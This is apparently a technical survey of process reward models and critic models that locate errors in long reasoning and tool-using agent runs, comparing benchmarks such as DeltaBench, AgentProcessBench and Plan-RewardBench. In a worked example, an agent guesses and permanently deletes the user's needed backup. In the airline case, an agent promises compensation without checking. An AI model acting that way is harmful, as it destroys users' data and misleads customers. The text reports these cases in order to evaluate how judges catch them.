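Suppose sections 3 and 6 of a six-section output are wrong, and a PRM scores the sections, in order, 0.91, 0.84, 0.41, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.58. The lowest score belongs to section 5, which is correct, so HitRate@1 is 0. The three lowest scores belong to sections 5, 3 and 4, which include one of the two wrong sections, so HitRate@3 is 50 per cent. HitRate@5 is 100 per cent, but it counts five of the six sections. The measure is most informative at $k = 1$.

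### Results in 2025

| Model | Type | Recall | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | critic | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | critic | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | critic | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | critic | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | critic | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| o1-mini | critic | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
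| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| Skywork 7B | PRM | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The most surprising score is o1-mini's 19.9, since the model had the highest score on ProcessBench in 2024. Its score on mathematics alone is even lower, at 16.7, so the other subjects do not explain the result. He and colleagues examined why similar models failed and found that o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking often declared an output free of errors without checking it properly. They also found that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to solve the problem instead of checking the output.

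These failures count heavily on DeltaBench because almost every output contains an error. Among the critics in the table, recall varies much more than precision, so the ranking partly reflects how readily each model flags errors. GPT-4-turbo comes first mainly because it flags more sections, though nearly two-thirds of its flags are wrong. A set with more successful outputs would penalise frequent flagging more.

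Models often miss even the first error. GPT-4-turbo identified it in 57 per cent of outputs, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 30 per cent. Most models did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36 and 23 respectively. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36 per cent lower on its own outputs than on other models', a larger gap than one would expect from the self-checking results on Hard2Verify.

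The PRM scores depend strongly on the threshold. He et al. also tried setting it at the lowest 5 per cent of rewards, which raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 29.2 to 46.5, above GPT-4-turbo, and that of Skywork 7B from 2.2 to 23.5. They consider the higher figures overestimates because a quantile forces each PRM to reject a fixed proportion of the text. But the main rule has nearly the same effect when scores are normally distributed, and both rules use the test set's own scores. The main rule also seems to have worked badly for the Skywork PRM, whose rewards must contain some information about where the errors are, since its HitRate@1 is 32 per cent.

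The "5 per cent" threshold probably comes from the scores of individual steps, so that one low-scoring step is enough to flag a section. It cannot refer to whole sections, because 5 per cent of DeltaBench's sections is less than one per output. With so few flags, of which about 40 per cent were right, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B could not have found the reported 74 per cent of the wrong sections.

DeltaBench therefore does not show whether the best PRM of early 2025 was better or worse than the best critic. It gives firmer evidence that the larger Qwen PRM was no better than the smaller one. The 7-billion-parameter version leads under both cuts and has a HitRate@1 of 49 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the larger version.

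### What happens as outputs get longer

Critic models do worse on longer outputs. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored well on outputs of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but all the critics scored markedly lower on outputs of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens. The PRMs' scores stayed roughly level across lengths, though they were lower on average. He et al. attribute this stability to PRMs scoring one section at a time instead of judging the whole output at once.

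That explanation is plausible, but longer outputs also tend to come from harder problems, so length may not be the only cause. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of agent runs, accuracy at locating the first error fell more than accuracy on individual steps.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) supports checking claims one at a time. Its method, ARES, uses a language model to test whether each claim follows from what came before. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES had the best macro-F1 of the methods compared on both DeltaBench and PRMBench, while judging the whole chain at once did poorly on DeltaBench. When Qwen3-4B was used instead, it classified most claims as following from the earlier ones, and ARES lost its advantage over a simpler check.

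For models released in 2026, the closest comparisons come from long agent runs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) divides 1,000 research-agent runs into spans by meaning and, like DeltaBench, requires a model to list every wrong span. GPT-5.4 reached a macro-F1 of 33.9 and identified the first error in 14.9 per cent of all runs, but in only 5 per cent of the 400 harder ones. Using GPT-5.4 inside the coding agent Claude Code raised its overall macro-F1 to 37.7 and its first-error rate to 17.5 per cent.

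*CatchBench* (2026) sets an easier task: models name only the step that decided a failed run. GPT-5.5 was right 45 per cent of the time, and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, still missed about half. The test cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have hidden some of the evidence. Even so, the weakness DeltaBench found in 2025 does not seem to have disappeared in better models.

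### Where a step ends

DeltaBench tests PRMs on sections of up to 50 steps, although they were trained to score short steps. A section with one small slip also gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout, and a section counts as wrong even if the model corrects its mistake two lines later.

Researchers have not agreed on a better unit. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use three in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. To study how reasoning develops, they begin a new step at each "Alternatively", because "Wait" occurs too often and "Let me verify" too rarely. When they apply a PRM, they end a step at each blank line. For an experiment that needs a fixed computing budget, they treat the first 512 tokens as the first step.

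In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned the policy model to write its reasoning in meaningful units. For training data, they took about 2,000 long solutions, removed the line breaks and had a language model divide them into such units, much as the ProcessBench team did. This gives cleaner steps, but only in that model's solutions. Output from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, still has to be divided before a PRM can score it.

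### Mistakes that the model corrects

Self-correction makes labelling harder. Suppose the policy returns to the baker's problem and writes:

1. 7 × 12 = 74.
2. 74 − 30 = 44.
3. Wait, 7 × 12 is 84.
4. 84 − 30 = 54.

Yang and colleagues use two rules for such a solution, because neither stopping at the first error nor rejecting every step after it is suitable. Under *error propagation*, which is like the strict rule in Hard2Verify, step 2 is wrong because it builds on step 1. Under *error cessation*, a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach, so steps 3 and 4 are right.

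An appendix to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes judging only the reasoning that the model hasn't retracted. It represents a solution as a graph in which each result points back to the results it depends on. Retracting a result removes it from the graph. Here, the graph contains an error after step 2 but not after step 3, so the verdicts match Yang and colleagues' labels. They would differ if the solution also contained a second, uncorrected error, because step 3 itself would still be right but the reasoning as a whole would remain unsound.

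Monte Carlo labelling can credit a wrong step if the model later corrects it. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues have a language model check whether each successful continuation reached the answer by revising the step in question. Continuations that did so no longer count as successes. In the first baker example, this would lower the label of step 1 from 5/8 to 0.

Monte Carlo labels also take more compute and are less consistent when solutions are long. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each. When they labelled the same 1,000 solutions with two completers, the hard labels agreed on only 79 per cent of steps, and agreement was lower for solutions with more steps.

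To see how existing PRMs handle self-correction, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers. In one set every step is correct, and in the other the model makes a mistake and then fixes it.

| PRM | Accepts error-free solutions | Accepts self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork 7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 79% | 27% |

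The drop for Math-Shepherd is very large, but flaws in the PRM may not explain all of it. A self-corrected solution contains a wrong step, so a PRM is right to give that step a low score. Whether that low score makes the whole solution fail depends on how the tester combines the step scores. Self-corrected solutions are also likely to be longer, which gives the PRM more chances to reject a correct step.

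Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model apply their two rules to 1.7 million samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the labels. On the steps of 800 solutions, their PRM had an F1 for correct steps of 82.8, compared with 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Qwen PRM accepted 97 per cent of the correct steps, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. Math-Shepherd accepted only 38 per cent of the correct steps. The test labels came from o1 and human annotators following the same approach as the training labels, which gives the new PRM an advantage. The new PRM was also better at choosing among 64 sampled solutions to MATH problems, a test that checks only the final answer. Its choices were right 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for the next best PRM.

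### Context windows of about 4,000 tokens

A language model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. Liao and colleagues note that most open PRMs have windows of around 4,000 tokens, while reasoning models may write 32,000. *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a limit of 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which belongs to the same family as the Qwen PRMs. In that work, the researchers raised the limit to 16,384 because many outputs were too long during training.

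An average DeltaBench output would not fit into 4,096 tokens, even without the problem statement. A tester can cut the output off, run the PRM beyond the length it was built for, or give the PRM one window of the output at a time. Cutting loses any later errors. A window may include "since $n$ is even" but not the earlier passage that established it, so the PRM cannot check whether the claim is justified. Each of these methods can lower a PRM's score for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability. This makes the Qwen PRMs' similar scores across lengths harder to interpret.

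### False alarms that add up

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long output. Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct steps, and that these false alarms are independent. A correct solution with $n$ steps passes without any flag with probability

$$0.98^n$$

If a PRM wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct steps, and these errors are independent, 87 per cent of correct solutions with 7 steps pass. Seven is about the average on ProcessBench. The share falls to 72 per cent for 16 steps, the average number of sections in DeltaBench, and to 34 per cent for 53, the maximum. If the PRM scores every paragraph separately and a solution has 200, fewer than 2 per cent of correct solutions pass. To pass 87 per cent of correct solutions with 53 sections, the PRM must flag no more than about 0.27 per cent of correct sections, whereas it could do well on ProcessBench with a false-alarm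 rate many times higher.

In practice false alarms are not independent. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that marks errors in long reasoning and the later steps that depend on them. In one solution, the tool wrongly rejected an early statement about sums of consecutive integers and so flagged 18 steps in a row. The calculation therefore underestimates how many solutions pass, because 18 false alarms in one solution cause only that solution to fail. But this clustering makes the result worse for anyone who needs to know which steps are sound.

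DeltaBench barely measures this problem because it contains so few successful outputs. Flagging a correct section lowers precision, but the benchmark has no score for how many correct solutions would be accepted. The rule for combining step scores also matters, because taking the lowest step score tends to give a 53-step solution a lower score than a seven-step one.

### PRMs trained on thinking and answers together

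Many reasoning models write a long, disorderly passage of thinking and then a short, tidy response. Existing PRMs were trained mainly on text like the response. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these PRMs can also judge the thinking. They collected solutions to 1,000 problems from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini thinking model, then scored the thinking and the final responses with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The two models' scores overlapped heavily for the thinking but were easier to tell apart for the final responses. This is only indirect evidence that the PRM judges thinking poorly, because telling two models' outputs apart is a different task from finding errors.

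A second experiment used PRMs to select training data. Zou and colleagues had each PRM rank 59,000 solutions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the top 1,000, and measured the resulting model's accuracy:

| Source of the 1,000 solutions | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 67.8% |
| Random choice | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reading only the response | 77.8% |
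| Selected by people | 78.8% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 84.8% |

Math-Shepherd chose no better than chance, and the large Qwen PRM did slightly better when it ignored the thinking altogether.

ReasonFlux-PRM, the team's own model, learns from a step reward with three parts. The first measures how similar a thinking step is in meaning to the corresponding part of the final response. The second is GPT-4o's judgement of the step's quality, and the third measures how well the step follows from the one before. The model also learns from a reward for the whole solution. GPT-4o extracts the solution's general strategy, another model attempts the problem several times with that strategy, and the reward is the share of correct answers. To rank solutions, the team adds the average step reward to the whole-solution reward, weighted by $\alpha$.

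Similarity to the response is a questionable sign of validity, because a mistake that survives into the answer may score high and a sound attempt that the model later abandoned may score low. The formula for combining the three parts can make this worse by giving the most weight to the highest one. If a false step scores 0.9 for similarity, 0.1 for quality and 0.5 for coherence, the combined reward is about 0.60, while the plain average is 0.50.

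The evidence that ReasonFlux-PRM is useful is stronger than the evidence that it finds errors. When it was part of the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 rose to 77.2 per cent, compared with 74.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 73.6 for a rule that checks only the answer. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o, which supplied much of the training signal. The main data-selection results also seem to mix settings, since the paper's comparison of weights gives the reported 84.8 on MATH500 for $\alpha = 1.0$ but the reported 40.0 on the 2024 AIME competition for $\alpha = 0.8$. The model still beats human selection on MATH500 by at least 4.8 points at either weight. On AIME, which has 30 problems, a gain of 6.7 points is two more correct answers.

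### PRMs that reason before judging

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a PRM called ThinkPRM to write a long check of each step before giving a verdict. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. These contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1 per cent of PRM800K. For comparison, the team trained a PRM that outputs only scores, using the same base model and all of PRM800K. ThinkPRM-14B, fine-tuned on the 1,000 checks, outperformed it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench.

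The fine-tuning mattered because reasoning models are unreliable checkers without it. Changing a few words in the prompt moved their ProcessBench scores by up to 3 or 4 points. Some models solved the problem from scratch, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks usually used fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones used 7,000 or 8,000. Similar behaviour might partly explain the reasoning models' poor results on DeltaBench.

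*GenPRM* (2025) also has a PRM write out its reasoning before each verdict and lets it run code to check calculations. The 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on ProcessBench when given more computation for checking.

These results show that longer checks help with the short solutions in ProcessBench. They don't show that the same PRMs can check long solutions, because only the PRM's own chain of thought is long here. Khalifa and colleagues found that after ThinkPRM judges one step wrong, it becomes more likely to reject the steps that follow, which they call *step label interference*. Long solutions would probably expose this weakness. In the self-corrected baker solution, a PRM with this problem might correctly reject step 1 and then reject the correction as well. ThinkPRM's scores also cluster near 0 and 1, and writing a check for every step takes much more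 computation than outputting a number.

### Scoring in both directions

A standard PRM scores "7 × 12 = 74" before it reaches the correction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, add a second pass that reads the steps in reverse order, so that the later steps can inform the score of an earlier one. Their model, BiPRM, combines the forward score and the backward score of step $t$ as

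$$r_t = \sigma_t\, r_t^{\text{forward}} + (1-\sigma_t)\, r_t^{\text{backward}}$$

A small added network computes the weight $\sigma_t$ for each step. This is useful because the forward pass is better on late steps, where it has processed most of the solution, and the backward pass is better on early ones.

The backward pass raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average ProcessBench score from 24.6 to 30.2 across three training methods, but the gains were uneven. With one method the OlympiadBench score rose from 13.3 to 32.9, while with another the GSM8K score rose only from 50.7 to 50.8. BiPRM also chose better solutions in all 54 best-of-N comparisons. Running the passes in parallel adds only about 5 per cent to the waiting time, though the PRM still processes each solution twice.

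Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested BiPRM only on short solutions, averaging about 3 steps in the best-of-N tests and 7 on ProcessBench. A backward pass seems well suited to solutions that correct themselves, since it reads a correction such as "wait, 7 × 12 is 84" before it scores the mistake. But it needs a finished solution, and each pass has to fit into the same short context window.

### Errors at the start

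DeltaBench counts every wrong section equally, but an early error may do more damage than a late one. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems, stopped the model at its first "Alternatively" and made it answer immediately. On problems the model solved some of the time, final accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower when this early answer was wrong than when it was right.

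This doesn't prove that first-step errors cause the failures. A wrong early answer may only mean that the first step was incomplete, and some attempts may go badly from the start for other reasons. Liao and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly by giving models a correct derivation as the first step, either intact or with its final number changed by 1 or 10. The change cut accuracy from 94.8 to 28.5 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 71.4 to 37.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The effect is causal, but the test is artificial, because an otherwise complete derivation that ends in a wrong number practically gives the model a wrong answer.

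Errors that a model made on its own had a smaller effect. Liao and colleagues collected 53 problems, each with a flawed first step written by the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and had eight reasoning models continue from that step. For most of the models, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 11.4 points, or two to six problems, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected. The team had selected first steps from which two smaller models failed to recover, so the average first-step error may be even less harmful.

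Early errors are also the easiest to check, because a short context window is enough. Liao and colleagues sampled the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions, scored them with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and let the policy finish only the best 16. A majority vote among these was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used less than 30 per cent of the tokens. Replacing the PRM with a larger one, or with an outcome reward model, made little difference. Some of the saving may therefore arise because a vote among 16 solutions is often nearly as good as one among 64, rather than because the PRM recognises bad starts.

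## AgentProcessBench: steps taken by tool-using agents

A tool-using agent is a language model that searches the web, runs code or calls other software, then uses the result to decide what to do next. Each step changes what the agent sees afterwards, and some steps change things outside the conversation. An agent that deletes the wrong file may not be able to recover it, even if it notices the mistake one step later. In a mathematics problem, by contrast, the solution is only text, so a model that has written "7 × 12 = 74" can go back and correct the line.

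Other failed actions do no harm. An agent that opens an unfamiliar data file may guess a column name, get an error message and then look up the real names. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) collected steps like this from data-analysis runs that ended in the right answer, and found that existing PRMs often scored them as fatal errors. PRMs also missed *silent errors*, where the code runs without an error message but gives a wrong result. In one case, an agent reported drawing a buffer zone around proposed roads on a map, and the PRM accepted the step even though the zone was missing from the saved image.

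PRMs trained on mathematics were poor at choosing between such runs. Qiu and colleagues sampled 16 runs for each question in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B chose a run with the right answer 29.1 per cent of the time, while a majority vote was right 38.0 per cent of the time. DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained, reached 40.9 per cent. It can run code to check a step, and it gives half credit for a mistake that the agent can still correct. A version with neither feature reached 38.9 per cent, so most of DataPRM's lead over the mathematics PRMs probably comes from training on data-analysis runs.

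### Three labels for an action

AgentProcessBench, released in March 2026, contains 1,000 agent runs in which people labelled every step, 8,509 in total. Five models, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks come in equal numbers from four older benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (web research), BFCL (calling software functions over several turns) and τ²-Bench (customer service under a company's rules).

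A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. A step labeled 0 can be a failure, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error, whereas PRM800K's neutral label is for correct steps. Repeating a failed action without changing anything counts as −1, so the label depends on what the agent has already tried.

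After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task that the mistake doesn't affect. A judge that overlooks one early mistake can therefore lose credit on a long series of steps. Yang and colleagues used a similar rule for self-correcting solutions.

*AgentProcessBench* includes a run in which an airline customer claims to be a Gold member and demands the maximum compensation for a delayed flight. The agent promises a $50 certificate "as a Gold member" without checking. It then looks up her profile, sees that she is a regular member and tells her so. The annotators gave the promise −1 and every other step +1, and judged the run a success. Gemini 3 Flash accepted all the steps. GPT-5.2 caught the bad promise but also rejected three later steps and judged the run a failure.

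Two annotators with computer science degrees labelled each run independently. They agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps and settled disagreements by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. Unlike ProcessBench's team, they kept the disputed cases.

The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models. Their final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67 to 72 per cent of the time, which the team takes as a sign of independent judgement. The suggestions may still have raised the figure for agreement between annotators, because two people who see the same suggestions are more likely to choose the same label.

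### Results for 20 models

The benchmark has two scores. *Step accuracy* is the share of steps that the model labels the same way as the annotators. *First-error accuracy* is the share of runs in which it identifies the same first −1 step as the annotators, or correctly finds none. Step accuracy pools the steps of all 1,000 runs, so longer runs count for more, while first-error accuracy counts every run equally. The table shows half of the models.

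| Model | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
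| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Based on the published label frequencies and run lengths, a judge that gave every step +1 would have a step accuracy of roughly 63 per cent. Eight of the 11 Qwen and Llama models score below that, and a ninth scores about the same. On BFCL, where most steps are correct, the same judge would score about 77 per cent, and only Gemini and Kimi in thinking mode clearly beat it.

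First-error accuracy has a similar weakness. A judge that never reports an error is marked correct on every error-free run, whereas its balanced F1 on ProcessBench would be 0. Scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

Extended reasoning usually helped, and it helped Gemini more with finding the first error than with labelling steps. One exception was GPT-5.2, whose chat version clearly beat its thinking version on BFCL and τ²-Bench. Weak judges lost the most accuracy on harder tasks. From HotpotQA to GAIA, first-error accuracy fell by 17 points for Gemini without thinking and by 30 points for Qwen3-4B.

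Neutral steps were the hardest to label. The most common mistake by the two models that the paper examines closely was to call a neutral step correct, although *AgentProcessBench* describes the difficulty as telling neutral steps from wrong ones. Both models were generally too ready to label steps +1. A fruitless search is also hard to classify at the time, because it may be pointless repetition or part of a thorough search that the task requires. Only about 5 per cent of the steps are neutral, so a model can mislabel nearly all of them and still have a high step accuracy. First-error accuracy does not distinguish neutral steps from correct ones.

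The team also tested whether step labels help to choose among eight runs on each GAIA task. A judge first kept the runs it considered successful, then used its step labels to choose among them. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, the success rate rose from 56.6 per cent with whole-run verdicts alone to 64.2 per cent with step labels added. All five judges improved, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 53 tasks, in which case the gains range from one extra task to eight.

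All 20 models are general language models prompted as critics. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, later tested small models trained as generative PRMs. Their method rewards the PRM only for judging correctly whether the whole solution or run succeeds. It raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, about level with the Claude models tested in *LeanPRM*. On AgentProcessBench, it raised the same model's first-error accuracy only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the looser link between steps and outcomes in agent tasks. A run can fail because the agent omitted something it should have done, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

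### Choosing between two actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turned agent runs into 984 choices between a correct action and a plausible wrong one, given everything that had happened so far. In one case, the user wants files copied into another folder. The wrong action passes full file paths to a copy tool that works only in the current folder, and the correct one changes folder first.

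Three PRMs trained on mathematics chose correctly 51 to 53 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 75.1 per cent and GPT-5 reached 74.4 per cent. The best PRM that Li and colleagues trained for tool use scored 78.6 per cent, but part of its training data came from the same sources as the test.

The BFCL part of this benchmark looks unreliable. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three models that checked the labels, yet they scored only 44 and 46 per cent there, which is worse than chance. The test prompt or the labels are probably at fault. The mathematics PRMs also do badly on the other parts, though less uniformly.

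### Choosing between two whole runs

Plan-RewardBench gives a judge two complete runs for the same request and asks which is better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, released it in April 2026 with 1,171 pairs in four groups:

- *Complex planning* (484 pairs) tests whether the judge notices invented results, wasted calls and outdated plans.
- *Error recovery* (361 pairs) contains runs in which a tool fails and the agent has to respond.
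- *Tool irrelevance* (275 pairs) covers requests that need no tool, or one that the agent doesn't have.
- *Safety refusal* (51 pairs) covers requests that the agent should refuse, along with harmless ones that it should not.

Most of the runs are natural attempts by various models. Wang and colleagues made the rest by planting errors. They planted some of these through small edits to good runs, so that a judge couldn't reject the worse run for its style or length. Language models scored each run from 1 to 5, and each pair has a high-scoring run and a lower-scoring one. Language models then had to confirm the order in a further check.

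Two people also judged 291 of the pairs, and their agreement with each other had kappas between 0.71 and 0.86. These figures don't measure how often people agreed with the language models that supplied the labels.

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Each average in the table also includes three easier planning sets that have no column of their own.

| Judge | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Tool irrelevance | Safety refusal | Average |
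|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 65.0 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.7 | 74.9 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 66.8 |

Inf-ORM is a reward model that scores each run separately, and the other four are language models that read both runs together. The judges' averages are nearly equal, but their strengths are very different. GPT-5 is the best at safety refusal and no better than chance at hard planning. The individual scores are imprecise because there are only 73 hard planning pairs and 51 safety pairs, but the gap of almost 30 points between GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus on safety is too large to be noise.

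Judges often preferred an agent that called unnecessary tools over one that answered directly. They also gave credit for retrying a failed call even when the agent had changed nothing, and sometimes favoured a run that completed the original plan after the user had changed the request. An agent trained on such judgements might learn to take steps that don't help complete the task.

#### The effect of length

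Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most for the language models. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because language models have to read two runs at once, while a reward model such as Inf-ORM scores one at a time.

That collapse must rest on few pairs. No single run exceeds 30,000 tokens, even with the tool descriptions included, and the average in each group is below 6,600. Grouping the pairs by number of turns gives a different result:

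| Turns | Language-model judges | Reward models with one score per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

Here the language models do better on the longest runs, and the shortest runs are among the hardest. Many of the short pairs test whether the agent needed a tool, so both task type and length affect these figures.

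### When step labels and the verdict disagree

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last year's backup, keep this year's, and email them the amount of free disk space. The agent does the following:

| Step | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the backup folder and finds two undated files, A and B | +1 |
| 2 | Looks for a log that gives their dates, but there is none | 0 |
| 3 | Guesses that A is the older file and permanently deletes it; A was this year's backup | −1 |
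| 4 | Measures the free disk space correctly | +1 |
| 5 | Emails the user the correct figure | +1 |

Steps 4 and 5 don't depend on the wrong guess, so they keep their positive labels. Three of the five steps are good and only one is bad, but the run fails because the user lost the backup they needed.

A second agent also lists the folder (+1), searches three places for the dates without finding them (0, 0, 0), and then asks the user which file to delete (+1). Its steps are 40 per cent positive, compared with 60 per cent for the first agent, and both runs have an average label of 0.4. The second run is better overall, because the agent has done no damage and can still finish the task.

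Step labels don't capture this difference because −1 covers both a badly worded search and a destroyed file. An agent that gives up can also score well on step labels. In AgentProcessBench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped early on difficult tasks. If the first agent had deleted the right file but forgotten the email, all its steps might have been acceptable, but a judge of the whole run could count the missing email against it.

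A pairwise verdict doesn't identify step 3 as the mistake, so it gives a developer little help in correcting the agent. It is also only relative, so if both agents had deleted the wrong file, one would still have won. In the airline case, comparing the run with a worse one would have hidden the unchecked promise of compensation.

Some newer benchmarks use an absolute verdict on each run. *OSReward* (2026) has human verdicts on 1,019 runs by agents that operate a computer, some as long as 100 steps. Its hard subset comes from runs on which the annotators disagreed. The best judge scores below 70 per cent on this subset and the average judge scores 52 per cent, though the labels for these runs are also the least certain.

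CUAStepBench, introduced in *SeekJudge* (2026), covers 278 computer tasks, with a human verdict on every run and a correct-or-wrong label on every step. Only about 500 of its roughly 5,000 steps are wrong, so a judge that accepted everything would be about 90 per cent accurate. The benchmark therefore uses F1 on the wrong steps instead of accuracy. On whole runs, a human expert reached an F1 of 82.2 against the reference verdicts, so people don't always agree on whether an agent has completed its task.

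## Choosing among whole solutions: best-of-N tests and how step scores are combined

Best-of-N tests measure how well a PRM picks the best of several sampled solutions to a problem. A PRM that is good at finding wrong steps may still pick badly, because picking requires a single score for each solution, and those scores must be comparable across solutions of different lengths and styles. The tests need an answer key but no step labels, and researchers relied mainly on them before ProcessBench appeared.

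### How the test works

For each problem, the tester samples N solutions from a policy. The PRM scores every step, and an *aggregation rule* turns the step scores of each solution into one number. The tester keeps the solution with the highest number and compares its final answer with the answer key. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems where that answer is correct.

This figure means little without reference points. Suppose a policy attempts the baker's problem eight times, and three solutions end in 54, the correct answer, four in 44 and one in 52. Picking a solution at random succeeds three times in eight. Averaged over many problems, this success rate is the policy's accuracy on a single attempt, known as *pass@1*. A majority vote takes the most common final answer, here 44, and fails. The problem still counts towards *pass@8*, the share of problems for which at least one of eight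 solutions is right, which is the highest accuracy any selection method can reach.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over seven test sets, pass@1 is 57.4 per cent, majority voting scores 62.5 and pass@8 is 72.8. Majority voting closes a third of the gap between random choice and perfect selection without any reward model. A PRM that can't beat majority voting on the same solutions adds computation without improving accuracy, at least when the problems have short answers that can be counted.

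Some PRMs do worse than random choice. Gan and colleagues trained a PRM on part of PRM800K and used it to choose among solutions to MATH500 problems generated by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The PRM chose a correct solution 46.0 per cent of the time, below the Qwen3 model's pass@1 of 51.6 per cent.

### Comparing training labels on both tests

In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen group, described how their first attempt to build a PRM had gone wrong. They had followed the usual method of collecting problems with known answers, about 500,000 in this case, sampling six to eight solutions to each, and labelling every step by Monte Carlo estimation with eight continuations. For the best-of-N test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, including GSM8K, OlympiadBench and the science questions from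 a general knowledge test. The team scored each solution by multiplying its step scores.

The majority vote was right 66.2 per cent of the time, and pass@8 was 74.7 per cent. All three PRMs did worse than the vote, with 65.5 for the one trained on hard Monte Carlo labels, 64.4 for the one trained on soft Monte Carlo labels, and 64.9 for the one trained on PRM800K. On ProcessBench, both Monte Carlo models scored 40.2, far below the PRM800K model's 56.5, although they had much more training data.

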